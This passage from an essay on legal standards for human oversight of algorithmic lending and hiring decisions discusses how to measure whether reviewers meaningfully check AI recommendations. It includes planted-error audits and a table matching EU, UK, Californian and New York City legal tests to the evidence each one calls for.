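The loan officer could reasonably reply that she read all 1,000 files, found nothing wrong, and would have stopped a bad recommendation if there had been one. Her record of agreement can't disprove this, so a court should also consider how long she had for each file, what training and information she received, and whether she could depart from the advice without being punished. Baum and Laux accept much of this. They write that an overseer needs the right capacities, information and authority, and that watching without intervening can be a large part of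 effective oversight.

Evidence of this kind is most useful for showing that real review was impossible. If the officer handles 120 files in a six-hour day and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can't have properly checked more than 36 of them. Showing that review did happen is harder, because someone with ample time and training may still approve everything unread. The doctors in Pakistan, for example, had been trained in AI but still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

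The bank could test the officer without affecting real applicants by adding past applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to her work and counting how many of the errors she catches. The result alone would not settle the legal question, because there is no agreed standard for how much oversight is enough. If she caught 60% of the planted errors, a court would have to decide whether that was adequate for loans.

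### Matching the tests to measurements

The laws differ in what someone has to prove, so different measurements bear on them:

| Legal test | Most relevant measurement |
|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment: the lender "draws strongly" on the score | Refusals just above and below the lender's cutoff, or with the score shown and hidden at random |
| Britain: "meaningful human involvement" | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, along with the time and information they have for each case |
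| California: the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Tests of whether reviewers interpret outputs correctly, logs of which documents they open, and what happens to staff who depart from the advice |
| New York City: the output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | The employer's scoring formula, and how many hires change when the AI's score is removed from it |
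| AI Act, Article 14: effective oversight | Number of harmful errors that reach people with and without the overseer |

An employer can easily recalculate its formula without the AI's score if the other scores already exist, but this assumes that interviewers would have given the same scores without seeing the AI's. If they did see it, the employer would have to hide it from some interviewers, chosen at random, to find out how much it influenced their scores.

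A lender could do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. Suppose its staff catch nine in ten planted errors but still refuse almost everyone with a low score, because the scores are usually right. In Britain, the lender would have good evidence of meaningful human involvement. In the EU, an applicant could use the refusals to argue that the credit agency had already made the decision.
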